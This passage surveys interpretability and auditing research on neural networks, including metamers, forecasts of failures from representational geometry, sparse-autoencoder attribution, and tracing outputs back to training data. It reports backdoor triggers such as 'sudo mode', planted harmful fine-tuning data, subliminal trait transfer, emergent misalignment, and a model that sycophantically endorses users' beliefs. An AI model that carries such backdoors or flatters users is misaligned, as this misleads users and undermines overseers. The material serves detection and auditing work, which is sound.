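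About 20 people in each experiment sorted the images into 16 categories. Metamers from early stages were usually recognisable, but people did little better than chance on those from the last stages. This happened with all ten standard image networks in the main experiments. The result was similar for two speech networks, and people couldn't identify words in sounds that the networks recognised easily. Networks trained without labels had the same problem, so labels alone don't explain it.

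The matches were approximate, so h(x) and h(x′) were not exactly equal. But the correlation between the activations was generally close to 1, and small differences in match quality didn't predict whether people could recognise the result. A more serious limitation for an audit is that many late-stage metamers look like noise. They show that the network can represent an input very unlike the original in nearly the same way, but such inputs may never occur in deployment. The corpus searches for CLIP collisions are better evidence of failures that ordinary users might encounter.

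Training against small adversarial changes made the metamers easier to recognise, though still harder than natural images. This is compatible with the results on digits because the two tests differ, so a model can improve on one and get worse on the other. A metamer search starts from noise and isn't designed to change the true class, while the digit attacks look for a small change that alters it.

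Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to other networks. The other networks usually couldn't recognise metamers from the late stages of a standard network, and the metamers that people struggled to recognise were mostly the ones that other networks also failed to recognise. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) takes this as evidence that other models can judge metamers about as well as people can. Using models instead of people would make the check much cheaper, although a second model can't expose a collision that both models share.

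The judge doesn't need to assign labels. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) takes inputs that a reference model represents identically and measures how similar their representations are in a second model. The result also depends on the similarity measure. Suppose Model A judges Model C's collisions, with each circle paired with the square of the same colour. Swapping the members of every pair only reflects A's four points, so linear CKA would give a perfect score of 1. Measuring the distance between the two members of each pair would show that A separates them, because it places them 2 apart.

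## Forecasting failures from internal geometry

The searches described so far examine inputs that somebody has collected or constructed. Forecasting is more ambitious because it uses a model's representations of familiar material to predict where the model will fail on material that nobody has tested. With a reliable forecast, a developer testing a model in Russian could, for example, decide which facts to translate first.

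### Concepts that get in each other's way

In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to predict which combinations of concepts a language model will get wrong even though it handles each concept correctly alone. They start from superposition, the idea that a model stores far more features than it has dimensions. A four-dimensional space has room for only four directions at right angles to each other, so a fifth feature has to overlap with at least one of the others. But only a few features are active for any one input, so a suitable readout can in theory recover them exactly despite the overlap.

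That guarantee holds only without noise. Suppose a model represents "red" by the direction (1, 0) and "circle" by (0.6, 0.8). To measure "circle" without picking up any "red", a readout has to use only the second number and divide it by 0.8, which magnifies any error in that number by 1.25. If "circle" were at about (0.98, 0.2), the readout would have to divide by 0.2, magnifying the error five times. Lu and colleagues therefore expect more mistakes on inputs that combine concepts with similar directions.

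Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate a direction for each concept. For a word such as "jump", this is the average activation at that word across many commands. A language such as Spanish needs a whole set of directions, which the method takes from ordinary Spanish text.
2. Centre the activations by cluster. Activations tend to group by prompt format or type of task, and these groups can dominate the angles, so the method subtracts the average of an activation's own group from it.
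3. Calculate an interference score for each combination of concepts.
4. Rank the combinations by score and test the highest first.

If S is the set of directions a for the concepts in a combination, and |S| is the number of directions, the score is

CI = max over i in S of (1/|S|) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

where the sum runs over every other direction j in S. The score thus depends on the direction that overlaps most with the rest. For two concepts it is half the size of their cosine similarity, or 0.3 for "red" and "circle" in the first example. For three concepts with pairwise cosines of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the most crowded direction has a total of 0.7, so the score is about 0.23.

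### Testing the ranking

SCAN is a set of artificial commands, such as "jump left twice", that a model has to turn into a sequence of actions. Lu and colleagues trained small Transformers of different widths on between 4% and 80% of the distinct training commands and then scored new commands. In the 13 settings with enough successes and failures to analyse, the models failed more often on commands with higher scores, but the correlations between score and correctness were small, ranging from −0.04 to −0.28.

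The score might only reflect how common the words were in training. Lu and colleagues could check this for SCAN because they had its complete training data. In 11 of the 13 settings, the score correlated more strongly with correctness than word frequency or co-occurrence did.

They also trained 75 models on identical data, changing only the random seed, and predicted each model's failures from its own angles and from those of the other 74. When the 75 sets of angles were ranked from worst to best at predicting a model's failures, the model's own set came 42nd on average, compared with 38th by chance. This advantage was statistically significant but small. Much of what the score measures therefore seems to be shared by models trained on the same data.

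The score was less useful for two-word commands, where many errors came from confusing the instructions themselves, such as answering "jump twice" with three jumps.

The next test used two-hop questions, which combine two facts, as in "the birth year of the author of *1984*". Lu and colleagues kept only questions for which the model knew both facts, here who wrote the book and when George Orwell was born. Llama-3.2-3B still got 78% of the combined questions wrong. When they sorted the questions by interference score and averaged accuracy within bands, the score and accuracy correlated at −0.855. For individual questions the correlation was only −0.210, so the score accounts for about 4% of the variation in whether an answer is correct. The correlation is stronger across bands because averaging removes most of the other reasons why one question is harder than another.

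The ranking is still better than chance. A common measure is PR-AUC, which averages the share of real failures among the highest-ranked items as an auditor works down the list. A random order gives a PR-AUC about equal to the overall failure rate.

| Test | Model | Failure rate | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| Two-hop questions | OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
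| Two-hop questions | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |
| Facts in Dutch | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.219 | 0.419 |
| Facts in Korean | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.710 | 0.769 |
| Facts in Chinese | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.587 | 0.650 |
| Facts in Chinese | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.237 | 0.226 |

In the tests on facts, the model had to complete sentences in ten languages, such as "la capital de España es" in Spanish. The method compared the activations for the English version of each sentence with the set of directions for the other language, so it did not need the translated sentence. On Llama-3.2-3B, the method's ranking beat chance in all ten languages, by the most in Dutch and the least in Korean. On two other models, it beat chance in 19 of 20 cases.

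The exception was Chinese on Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen was trained on a lot of Chinese text, so it may retrieve some facts directly in Chinese instead of going through an English-centred representation. The angle between the English fact and the Chinese directions would then have little to do with its errors.

A forecast saves more work for facts tested in many languages than for two-hop questions. Anyone who has the two single questions and their answers can write the combined question with almost no effort and already knows its answer, so asking the model is easier than predicting what it will do. In contrast, testing 1,000 facts in ten languages requires 10,000 translations.

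### What the interference score needs and what it omits

The forecast for two-hop questions depends entirely on the centring step. Without it, the correlation with correctness changed from −0.210 to +0.178, and the ranking did slightly worse than chance. Higher scores still went with more errors within each pair of clusters, but pooling the pairs hid this trend because they differed in typical score and difficulty. Lu and colleagues identified the clusters by looking at a plot of the activations for the main model and by using K-means for the others. An auditor who centred on the wrong groups could get a useless or even reversed ranking.

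The method also needs some labelled combinations to choose which layer to use. The middle layers usually gave the best forecasts, but the best layer varied, and Lu and colleagues chose it using a validation set of 10% of the examples. The auditor must also name the concepts in advance and confirm that the model handles each one alone. The ranking can then identify unexpected combinations of those concepts, but it can't cover a concept the auditor didn't think to include.

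Forecasts for whole topics were less reliable than those for single questions. Across categories of two-hop questions, the correlation between interference and accuracy was −0.61 for Llama-3.2-3B, but weaker and not statistically significant for the other two models. Across topics within a language, the correlation was negative in nine of the ten languages and significant in five.

Angles also don't measure how often concepts occur together or how strongly each is active. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) argues that interference depends on these factors as well as on the directions. Overlap can even help. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), researchers trained networks to record which words occurred in passages of internet text. When features tended to occur together, the networks used the overlap between them to reconstruct the input more efficiently.

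Within roughly the first 10% of the two-hop ranking, accuracy in OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B did not rise steadily as the scores fell. Lu and colleagues think helpful overlap may explain this. The irregularity would matter to an auditor with a small budget, who would test only the top of the list.

Lu and colleagues have stronger evidence for the forecast than for the proposed explanation, because they did not change the angles inside a trained model to see whether its accuracy changed. Questions about obscure facts, for instance, might both have poorly separated representations and produce more errors. They could rule out simple effects of word frequency only in SCAN.

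### Forecasting which model will transfer better

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) look for a measurement on familiar data that predicts how well an image model's representation will work for new classes, such as types of aircraft when the model was trained on ordinary objects. They compare this approach to medicine's use of cholesterol levels, which researchers linked to heart disease before they understood the biology.

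Their measurements describe the cloud of points that each familiar class forms in the next-to-last layer. Suppose someone projects this space at random onto fewer and fewer dimensions. Let N be the smallest number of dimensions at which a linear classifier can still separate the classes at least half the time. For P classes,

N = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²))

D is the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions a class spreads over, with more weight on the points that matter most for separating it from other classes. R is the effective radius, which measures how far the class spreads relative to its centre. Ψ is the utility, a number from 0 to 1 that falls when the network compresses its classes in a way that does little to separate them.

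With two classes, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, reducing the effective dimension D from 10 to 5 reduces N from about 11 to about 6, which makes the familiar classes easier to separate. But Chou and colleagues found that lower effective dimension and lower utility were both warning signs of failure on new classes. They suggest that such networks have overspecialised, relying on a small set of features that suit the training classes.

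The first evidence came from networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different designs and training settings. All of them scored above 99% on the training images and between 88% and 95% on test images. To measure transfer, the researchers kept each network's representation fixed and trained a new linear classifier on photographs of other classes. CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted transfer poorly, and networks with nearly the same accuracy could differ widely. Networks with lower effective dimension and utility consistently transferred less well.

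The result did not extend to corrupted photographs of the original classes. For those, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

Chou and colleagues then examined 20 network designs trained on ImageNet, each with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights always had higher ImageNet accuracy. They forecast that the set with both higher dimension and higher utility would transfer better, and made no forecast when the two measures disagreed. They tested transfer on nine other image datasets.

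For example, the older weights of one version of MobileNet, a compact image network, had an effective dimension of 13.1 and a utility of 0.956, compared with 10.1 and 0.924 for the newer ones. The newer weights were about one percentage point more accurate on ImageNet, but the older ones did better on seven of the nine collections. On aircraft, the older weights scored 41.6% and the newer ones 34.9%.

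Of the 126 forecasts, 92 (73%) were correct. Choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time. However, the forecasts favoured the older weights in all but one of the 14 designs in the paper's results table, and always picking the older weights would have been right in 85 cases (67%). The geometry therefore added little to a simple rule about age, although nobody could have known that this rule would work before running the tests. For two of the largest models, both vision Transformers, only one of nine forecasts and four of nine forecasts were correct.

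This method ranks models, so it could help an auditor decide which of two models to examine more closely, but it doesn't show which images either will get wrong. Chou and colleagues leave open whether the misclassified images have anything in common. The transfer test measures the accuracy of a new classifier trained on the representation, so a low score is not a failure of the original model's output.

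### Whether a warning sign has to be a cause

Cholesterol is useful to doctors partly because lowering it reduces the risk of disease. A sign can also help predict an outcome even if changing the sign would not change the outcome, but researchers disagree about how far an auditor can trust such a sign when conditions change.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, argue for predicting a model's behavior from its internal causal mechanisms. They tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct had answered particular questions correctly, without using the correct answers. In one of their five tasks, the prompt names two people and then repeats one name, and the model has to give the other.

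Earlier research suggested that language models solve this task by working out whether the unrepeated name came first or second. Huang and colleagues looked for the directions in Llama's activations that carry this position. They ran the model on two prompts, a base and a source, and replaced part of the base activations with the corresponding part of the source activations:

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

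The rows of Q are the candidate directions and I is the identity matrix, so the formula replaces the base prompt's activations only along those directions. The researchers adjusted Q until this replacement changed the model's answer the way a change of position should.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, uses these directions to check a new answer. It copies the position signal from the new prompt into several prompts that the model has already answered correctly. For example, if the right name came first in the new prompt, copying its signal into a prompt about Anna and Ben, in that order, should make the model answer "Anna". The more consistently these replacements produce the expected answer, the higher the method's estimate that the original answer is correct.

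Huang and colleagues compared this with simpler methods, including probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations to separate right answers from wrong ones. The table shows the AUROC for some of these methods on the name task, with the original wording and with the prompt rewritten as a short story and a question. Llama's own accuracy fell from 98% to 71% with the new wording.

| Method | Original wording | New wording |
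|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.935 | 0.650 |
| Probe at the last token of the prompt | 0.822 | 0.444 |
| Probe on the causal directions | 0.914 | 0.665 |
| Probe on the background directions | 0.737 | 0.749 |

The last-token probe fell from useful to worse than guessing. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in 8 of the 10 settings where Huang and colleagues changed the wording, language or format of a task. On the name task, for example, counterfactual simulation scored 0.999 with the original wording and 0.997 when the prompts used Chinese names.

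That result doesn't isolate the value of causal features, because counterfactual simulation is also a different procedure that takes more compute. A fairer comparison uses the same type of probe on different activations. The probe on the causal directions beat the last-token probe in all six changed settings from the name task, a price task and a geography task. In the other four settings, the causal directions were at the last token, so the two probes gave nearly identical results.

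Causal features were more reliable in most of the tests, but the table shows one exception. With the new wording, the best of the three probes used the background directions, which are the part of the representation left after removing the causal directions.

Huang and colleagues found that some representations in early layers had a strong causal effect on the output but were poor predictors of whether it was correct. They suggest this is because the model computes these early steps easily whether or not it makes a mistake later.

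The approach also requires a good understanding of how the model solves the task. For a broad set of exam questions, the researchers knew only how the model handles the multiple-choice format, and the methods based on causal features did no better on the original questions than the model's confidence did.

### Patterns that predict a rule without carrying it out

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that a feature can predict a behaviour well without causing it. They trained 270 small Transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Both "(())" and "))((" have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but only "(())" is properly nested. Each training string had both properties or neither, so a model could get every answer right by checking for either one.

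All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings, but some accepted strings like "))((" and others rejected them. In 18 of the models, the answer depended only on the first bracket, a rule that would have caused many errors on ordinary strings. Li and colleagues suspect that this rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar input.

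To forecast a model's behaviour, the researchers looked at its attention heads, the components that set how much weight the model gives each earlier token. At the end of a string, some heads separated the positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from the rest. A person might guess that a model with such a head checks for nesting. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a head that did this on ordinary strings mostly followed the nesting rule on the unusual ones. Of all the models that mostly followed the rule, 68% had such a head.

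Forcing every head to spread its attention evenly removed these patterns. Models with one type of head then became worse at applying the nesting rule to unusual strings, while models with another type, called sign-matching heads, became better at it. The sign-matching heads had therefore been suppressing the rule, even though their presence predicted that a model would apply it.

That finding applies to heads that Li and colleagues classified by their behaviour on the unusual strings, but an auditor making a forecast would have only the ordinary strings. When the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the ordinary strings, removing the patterns tended to reduce nesting behaviour for both types of head. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings behaved differently on the unusual ones. The results for the heads used in the forecast therefore conflict less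 with a causal explanation than the headline result suggests.

In their experiments, removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unusual ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). An auditor who ran this kind of causal test only on familiar inputs could wrongly conclude that a component didn't matter.

Simpler forecasts were sometimes better. On models left out of the analysis, the presence of a relevant head predicted the rule with an AUROC of 0.85, while the number of layers and other training settings alone reached 0.95. When the settings themselves were new, the heads predicted the rule better, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.54 for the settings.

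In a second experiment, 79 language models learned to turn English statements into questions. An attention pattern again predicted which grammatical rule a model would apply to unfamiliar sentences, with an AUROC of 0.76. Removing the pattern changed the models' behaviour by less than one percentage point on average, so it had little effect on the rule in either direction. Li and colleagues describe the reversal in the bracket models as a "proof of existence", not a general result.

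These findings contradict those of Huang and colleagues less directly than they first appear to. Li and colleagues predicted which rule a whole model would follow. The same training process can produce both the rule and a side effect, so the side effect can help predict the rule across many models. Huang and colleagues predicted whether one model had answered a particular question correctly. A side effect may stop accompanying correct answers when the question's wording changes, as happened with the last-token probe.

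The two approaches also have different requirements. Li and colleagues had to test the behaviour of hundreds of similar models to learn that an attention pattern predicts a rule. An auditor of a single large model rarely has a comparable set of models. A method based on causal features can work with one model, but only if somebody already understands how that model performs the task.

### Finding the features behind a bad output

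An auditor who wants to correct a failure needs to find a feature that causes it, not just one that accompanies it. Removing the "cryptographic keys" feature in GPT-2 small, for example, did not fix the errors it accompanied. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, compares two ways of choosing which features to investigate in models that sometimes gave harmful or otherwise undesirable responses.

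OpenAI's earlier method compared a problematic model with a well-behaved one and picked the sparse autoencoder features whose activity differed most. The newer method, latent attribution, needs only the problematic model. It estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular response:

attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

In this formula, a is the model's activation at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The gradient g describes how small changes in the activation affect the loss, which is lower when the response is more probable. If a feature is 3 units above its average and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.2, its attribution is 0.6. A feature 10 units above its average that has no effect on the loss has an attribution of zero, although a search based on activity alone would rank it above the first.

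The method averages this figure over the prompt's tokens, then subtracts the result of the same calculation for an acceptable response to the same prompt. This removes much of what the two responses have in common. Testing each feature directly would be more accurate, but it would require a separate model run for each one, and the autoencoders typically have about two million features.

In the first case, a model that developers had trained to give inaccurate health information also began to behave badly on other subjects. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used 35 pairs of good and bad responses to choose the 100 features whose attribution differed most between the two. For comparison, they also chose the 100 whose activity differed most. They then strengthened or weakened each feature while the model wrote new responses, which GPT-5 graded.

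More of the features chosen by attribution could make the responses better or worse, and their average effect was larger. The same was true in a second case, which used 148 pairs and a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have.

The same feature had the highest attribution in both cases. It was associated with provocative and extreme language, and strengthening it increased bad behaviour by 53% in the first case and undesirable endorsement by 40% in the second. No other feature on either list of 100 had a stronger effect in that direction. The two failures look unrelated when judged only by the responses, so a search that grouped responses by subject might well have treated them as separate problems.

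The formula approximates a feature's effect by assuming it is proportional to the change in the feature's activity. This can be badly wrong if the effect levels off. For instance, a feature that matters only above a certain strength could have a gradient near zero and get almost no attribution. Changing features directly checks the ones the method selects, but it can't reveal causes the method missed.

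Latent attribution also starts from bad responses already found, so it explains known failures and doesn't forecast new ones. Dupre la Tour and Mossing did not test whether the provocative feature could predict which new prompts would produce bad responses. The method can identify a feature that contributes to a failure, but not the training examples from which the model learned it.

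## Tracing behaviour back to training examples

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chatbot on several thousand examples, and the chatbot then starts giving people instructions for insider trading. The developer will want to know which examples caused this. Training data attribution means estimating which training examples are responsible for a given output.

A claim that particular training examples caused a behaviour has to pass a counterfactual test, in which the developer removes or changes those examples, retrains the model in the same way, and checks whether the behaviour changes. The strictest version, leave-one-out, removes one example at a time and retrains the model each time, which is too expensive for a large language model. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes two other weaknesses of leave-one-out as a standard. Its results depend heavily on chance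 events in training, and it tends to miss the effects of groups of examples. If 20 examples all reinforce the same bad habit, removing any one of them leaves 19 that still reinforce it, so each looks harmless.

*Prototype Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the retraining question from two questions about the existing model: which internal features a training example shares with an output, and what happens when someone alters those features. Retraining can give a different answer because it may change the features themselves.

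### Two ways to avoid retraining

RepSim, short for representation similarity, ranks training examples by how close they are to the test case in the model's own representation space. In its usual form, h(z) is the final layer's activations at the last token of example z, and the score is

RepSim(z, z′) = h(z) · h(z′)

or the cosine of the angle between the two. The method assumes that an example matters if it lies close to the test case.

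Influence functions, which InfEmbed uses to group errors, start from the counterfactual. They ask how the model's settings would shift if a training example z counted slightly less, and how that shift would change the loss on a test example z′:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) lists how the loss on z responds to a small change in each setting. The Hessian, H, describes how the average gradient over the training data changes as the settings change. With this sign convention, a positive score means removing z would raise the loss on z′.

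The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum, that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it, and that the effect of removing an example is proportional to the effect of slightly changing its weight. Neural networks usually violate the first two assumptions. Researchers often add a small constant to the Hessian to make it invertible, but Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence that such repairs move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect. The Hessian also has a row and a column for every parameter, so large models require approximations. The crudest approximation, gradient similarity, omits the Hessian.

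Model A, a made-up example, shows how far these scores can diverge. Suppose its representations stay fixed while a linear readout is trained on the four coloured shapes to score circles 1 and squares −1. Training uses squared error and a small penalty on large weights, so every score falls slightly short of its target. The table gives ratings of each training example's responsibility for the red circle's score. The gradient and influence scores are in arbitrary units, and the last column gives the result of the counterfactual test.

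| Training example | RepSim | Gradient similarity | Influence | Red circle's shortfall after retraining without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 10 | 10 | 2 | Doubles |
| Red square | 8 | −8 | 0 | Stays the same |
| Blue circle | −8 | −8 | 0 | Stays the same |
| Blue square | −10 | 10 | 2 | Doubles |

The blue square is the least similar to the red circle, yet removing it does as much damage as removing the red circle. Without the blue square, the only blue shape left is a circle, so the readout starts to associate blue with circles and red with squares. RepSim ranks the red square second, although removing it makes no difference.

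Influence functions get all four right here because the Hessian corrects for the large variation in colour, much as whitening does. The example also favours them because its simple readout meets their assumptions. RepSim is also limited because it ignores the training labels. For a final layer of weights, gradient similarity is RepSim multiplied by a factor that reflects whether the two examples' errors point in the same direction.

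### The case for RepSim

In real language models, the simpler method often looks much better. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared RepSim with gradient similarity and two approximations that include the Hessian. They fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral, each with about seven billion parameters, and tested the methods on three tasks.

In the first task, the training data mixed 20 harmful requests and answers with a varying number of harmless ones, and each method had to trace a new harmful answer back to the harmful examples. The second task used examples of five emotions, ten kinds of grammatical transformation or ten kinds of arithmetic problem, and any training example of the same class counted as correct. In the third, phrases such as "sudo mode" made the model comply with harmful requests, and each method had to find training examples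 with the same phrase. The table shows how often each method's top choice was correct for Llama-2.

| Task | Best gradient-based method | RepSim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 50% of the training set | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| Harmful data, 8% of the training set | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotions | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Grammar | 39.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic | 99.0% | 100% |
| One trigger phrase | 73.0% | 100% |
| Five trigger phrases | 42.6% | 100% |

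RepSim did less well at finding all the harmful examples, which a developer needs to do to clean a dataset. When 8% of the data was harmful, its top 20 choices included about half of the 20 harmful examples for Llama-2 but only 16% for Mistral. Random choices would have included 8%, and the best gradient-based results were 14% for Llama-2 and 11% for Mistral.

Li and colleagues offer three explanations for why influence functions perform poorly. The constant added to the Hessian can outweigh it, leaving little more than gradient similarity. Fine-tuning may stop before the model reaches a minimum. They also argue that changes in a model's parameters don't track changes in its behaviour, because harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the parameters the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data broke the safety training. This last argument is weak because influence functions depend on the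 direction of a change as well as its size, and two changes of equal size can produce very different models.

### Why the same kind is not the same as the cause

All three tasks treat examples of the same kind as the most influential. There is good evidence that the harmful examples, as a group, caused the harmful answers. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 0.24% to 90.95%, while harmless examples alone left it at 0.48%. But that evidence came from training the model on different data. RepSim only had to recognise which examples were harmful, which an ordinary text classifier might have done without access to the model.

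In one check, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on only the examples each method had chosen, and RepSim's choices gave better results on emotions and grammar. This shows that the chosen examples were useful for learning the task, but not what the original model would have done without them.

RepSim may also fail to distinguish between different responses to the same prompt. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tested this with prompts that could contain a trigger for harmful responses. On prompts with the trigger, RepSim's average score was 0.492 for both the harmful response and a clean one, compared with 0.105 for a random ranking. One version of gradient similarity scored lower but did distinguish them, with 0.221 for the harmful response and 0.148 for the clean one. An auditor using this form of RepSim would get the same list of training examples when asking why a model complied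 with a request as when asking why it might refuse.

Similarity is least likely to help when the training examples look nothing like the behaviour they cause. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes an extreme case. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it write sequences of numbers, then filter out anything that refers to the trait. They fine-tune a copy of the original model on 10,000 of these samples and ask it questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" The copy can pick up the preference for cats, although a person who read the training data would find only numbers.

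Gradient-based methods could in principle find such causes because they don't depend on meaning. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three of these methods on three models and found that they could identify the responsible data in some settings, but not reliably. The researchers compared them with an existing method that looks for tokens on which differently instructed teachers diverge. This is a strong baseline, but it requires access to those teachers, which an auditor may not have.

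Similarity can still be useful for finding related material, as long as readers don't mistake the results for causes. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a model they built to pass its predictions through concepts people can name. For each part of an output, it also retrieves similar passages from the training data. The method averages the internal representations over that part, uses a small network to map the average into the space of a separate embedding model, and runs a nearest-neighbour search there. Madsen and colleagues say they do not estimate the effect of removing a passage, and they call their method "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account".

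### How much the methods disagree

If similarity and influence measured roughly the same thing, an auditor could use whichever took less computation. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, tested whether the two agree, using 12 methods. Four used gradients, three (including RepSim) used the model's internal states, two used embeddings from separate models, and three used word overlap. The researchers fine-tuned seven base models of up to eight billion parameters on each of five tasks, including mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. They then compared the methods' scores for 1,000 documents per model and task.

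The rank correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based methods was negligible. Two related methods could still average near zero if they gave the same ranking for some outputs and opposite rankings for others, but a second test makes this unlikely. For each output, Schoenegger and Roth used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. They fitted the prediction separately for each output, so even a reversed ranking would count as predictable. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and no gradient-embedding pair averaged more than 65%. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same type.

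A comparison using CKA showed that the representations behind plain gradients and Hessian-corrected gradients had similar structures, but the two methods' rankings of the documents barely correlated. A high CKA score therefore doesn't guarantee that two methods will trace a behaviour to the same training examples.

Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain models without the top-ranked documents, so their results don't show which type is right. Earlier comparisons by performance don't settle the question either. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark that covers data selection, toxicity filtering and the tracing of facts, found that no method was best at everything and that simple baselines were sometimes good enough. *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026) reports a similar result for image generators, where similarity in DINOv2 did slightly better than a method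 that follows how the generator produces a picture. The rankings also changed when the researchers trained the generator with a different random seed, so two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong.

### Retraining on controlled data

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions using models they trained from scratch. They chose a property, such as a grammatical rule, and trained one model on a full collection of text and another on the same collection without the sentences with that property. They looked for test sentences that only the first model handled correctly, and checked whether the training examples with the highest influence had the property.

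The models were small versions of GPT-2 trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. One of the four grammatical tests covered words like "anymore", which normally need a negation, as in "I'm not playing anymore". Removing sentences with such words from the training data lowered accuracy from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the model had learned the rule mainly from those sentences.

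On average, sentences with the target property had more influence than the rest. How many of them reached the top ten varied a great deal:

| Target property | Best share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | up to 51% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | up to 51% |
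| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% |
| Facts, such as the capital of a country | 35% |

Keyword matching found the sentences with "himself" or "herself" perfectly, and did as well as the best influence method on the "which" questions. It did worse on the other properties. Among the influence methods, the one that approximated the Hessian most faithfully was the most consistent, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest.

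Most of the other influential sentences for the grammatical tests were related to the rule in some way. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain "himself" but does link "boy" with a masculine pronoun. Such a sentence could be a real cause, even though a test based only on finding examples of the same kind would count it as an error. Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence for this from Dai and colleagues' study of 15 grammatical phenomena. Removing the most influential sentences that their filters had not matched lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences.

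The results for facts were harder to interpret. In the model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top ten sentences for facts such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned both names, and 66% mentioned just one. Some of the sentences with one name may have helped the model by making "Paris" a more likely answer in general. Others probably ranked highly because of a flaw in the scoring. It scales every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text like "Buenos Aires, October 23."

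The model's recall of facts also depended less on particular sentences. Of the 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, the full model recalled only 261 that the model trained without the relevant sentences did not. Sindlinger and colleagues used one random seed. They did not test RepSim, so the experiment doesn't compare the two approaches directly.

Removing examples that show a trait can have surprisingly little effect in larger models too. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee removed fine-tuning examples that showed a particular trait, such as bold formatting or a tendency to tell users "your feelings are valid", and retrained OLMo, an open language model. Most of the traits hardly changed. The model may have learned them from many other examples, or already had them before fine-tuning. In either case, a search could find clear examples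 of a trait, but removing those examples would not get rid of it.

### Combining representations and gradients

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) follows up the group's earlier comparison with representation gradient tracing (RepT), a method that uses both representations and gradients. RepT describes each example by two lists of numbers taken from one layer. The first is the representation of the last token of the prompt. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at the first token of the response, which indicates how that representation would have to change to make the response more likely. RepT joins the two lists and ranks training examples by cosine similarity.

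The team hid 250 harmful examples among 4,750 harmless ones and fine-tuned three models on the mixture. Between 98% and 100% of RepT's top 100 examples were harmful, compared with 43% to 56% for the best competing method. In another test, 250 of the 5,000 examples contained a trigger that changed the tone of the response. RepT was again almost perfect, while none of the other methods put more than 10 of these examples in its top 100. RepT also worked well on planted factual errors, such as training examples that gave "Na" as the symbol for silver.

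Removing either the gradient or the representation from RepT made the results worse, so the gradient did add something to the representation. On a version of Llama-2 with all its parameters fine-tuned, RepT took 0.43 hours, compared with 140 hours for the best competing method. Comparing clean and contaminated fine-tuning confirmed that the planted examples caused the behaviour as a group. But the evidence has the same gap as before, because the team did not remove the examples RepT ranked highest and retrain the model. In all of these tests, the training examples that caused the behaviour also resembled it.

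Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, did remove examples and retrain. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad material, such as incorrect medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Their method starts with a direction v in the representation space that stands for a concept, such as "evil". It then replaces the gradient of the loss on the test example, ∇L(z′), in the influence formula with the gradient of

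f(z′) = v · a(z′)

where a(z′) is the activation at the chosen layer. The score therefore estimates how a training example affects the strength of the concept, instead of how it affects the exact wording of one response.

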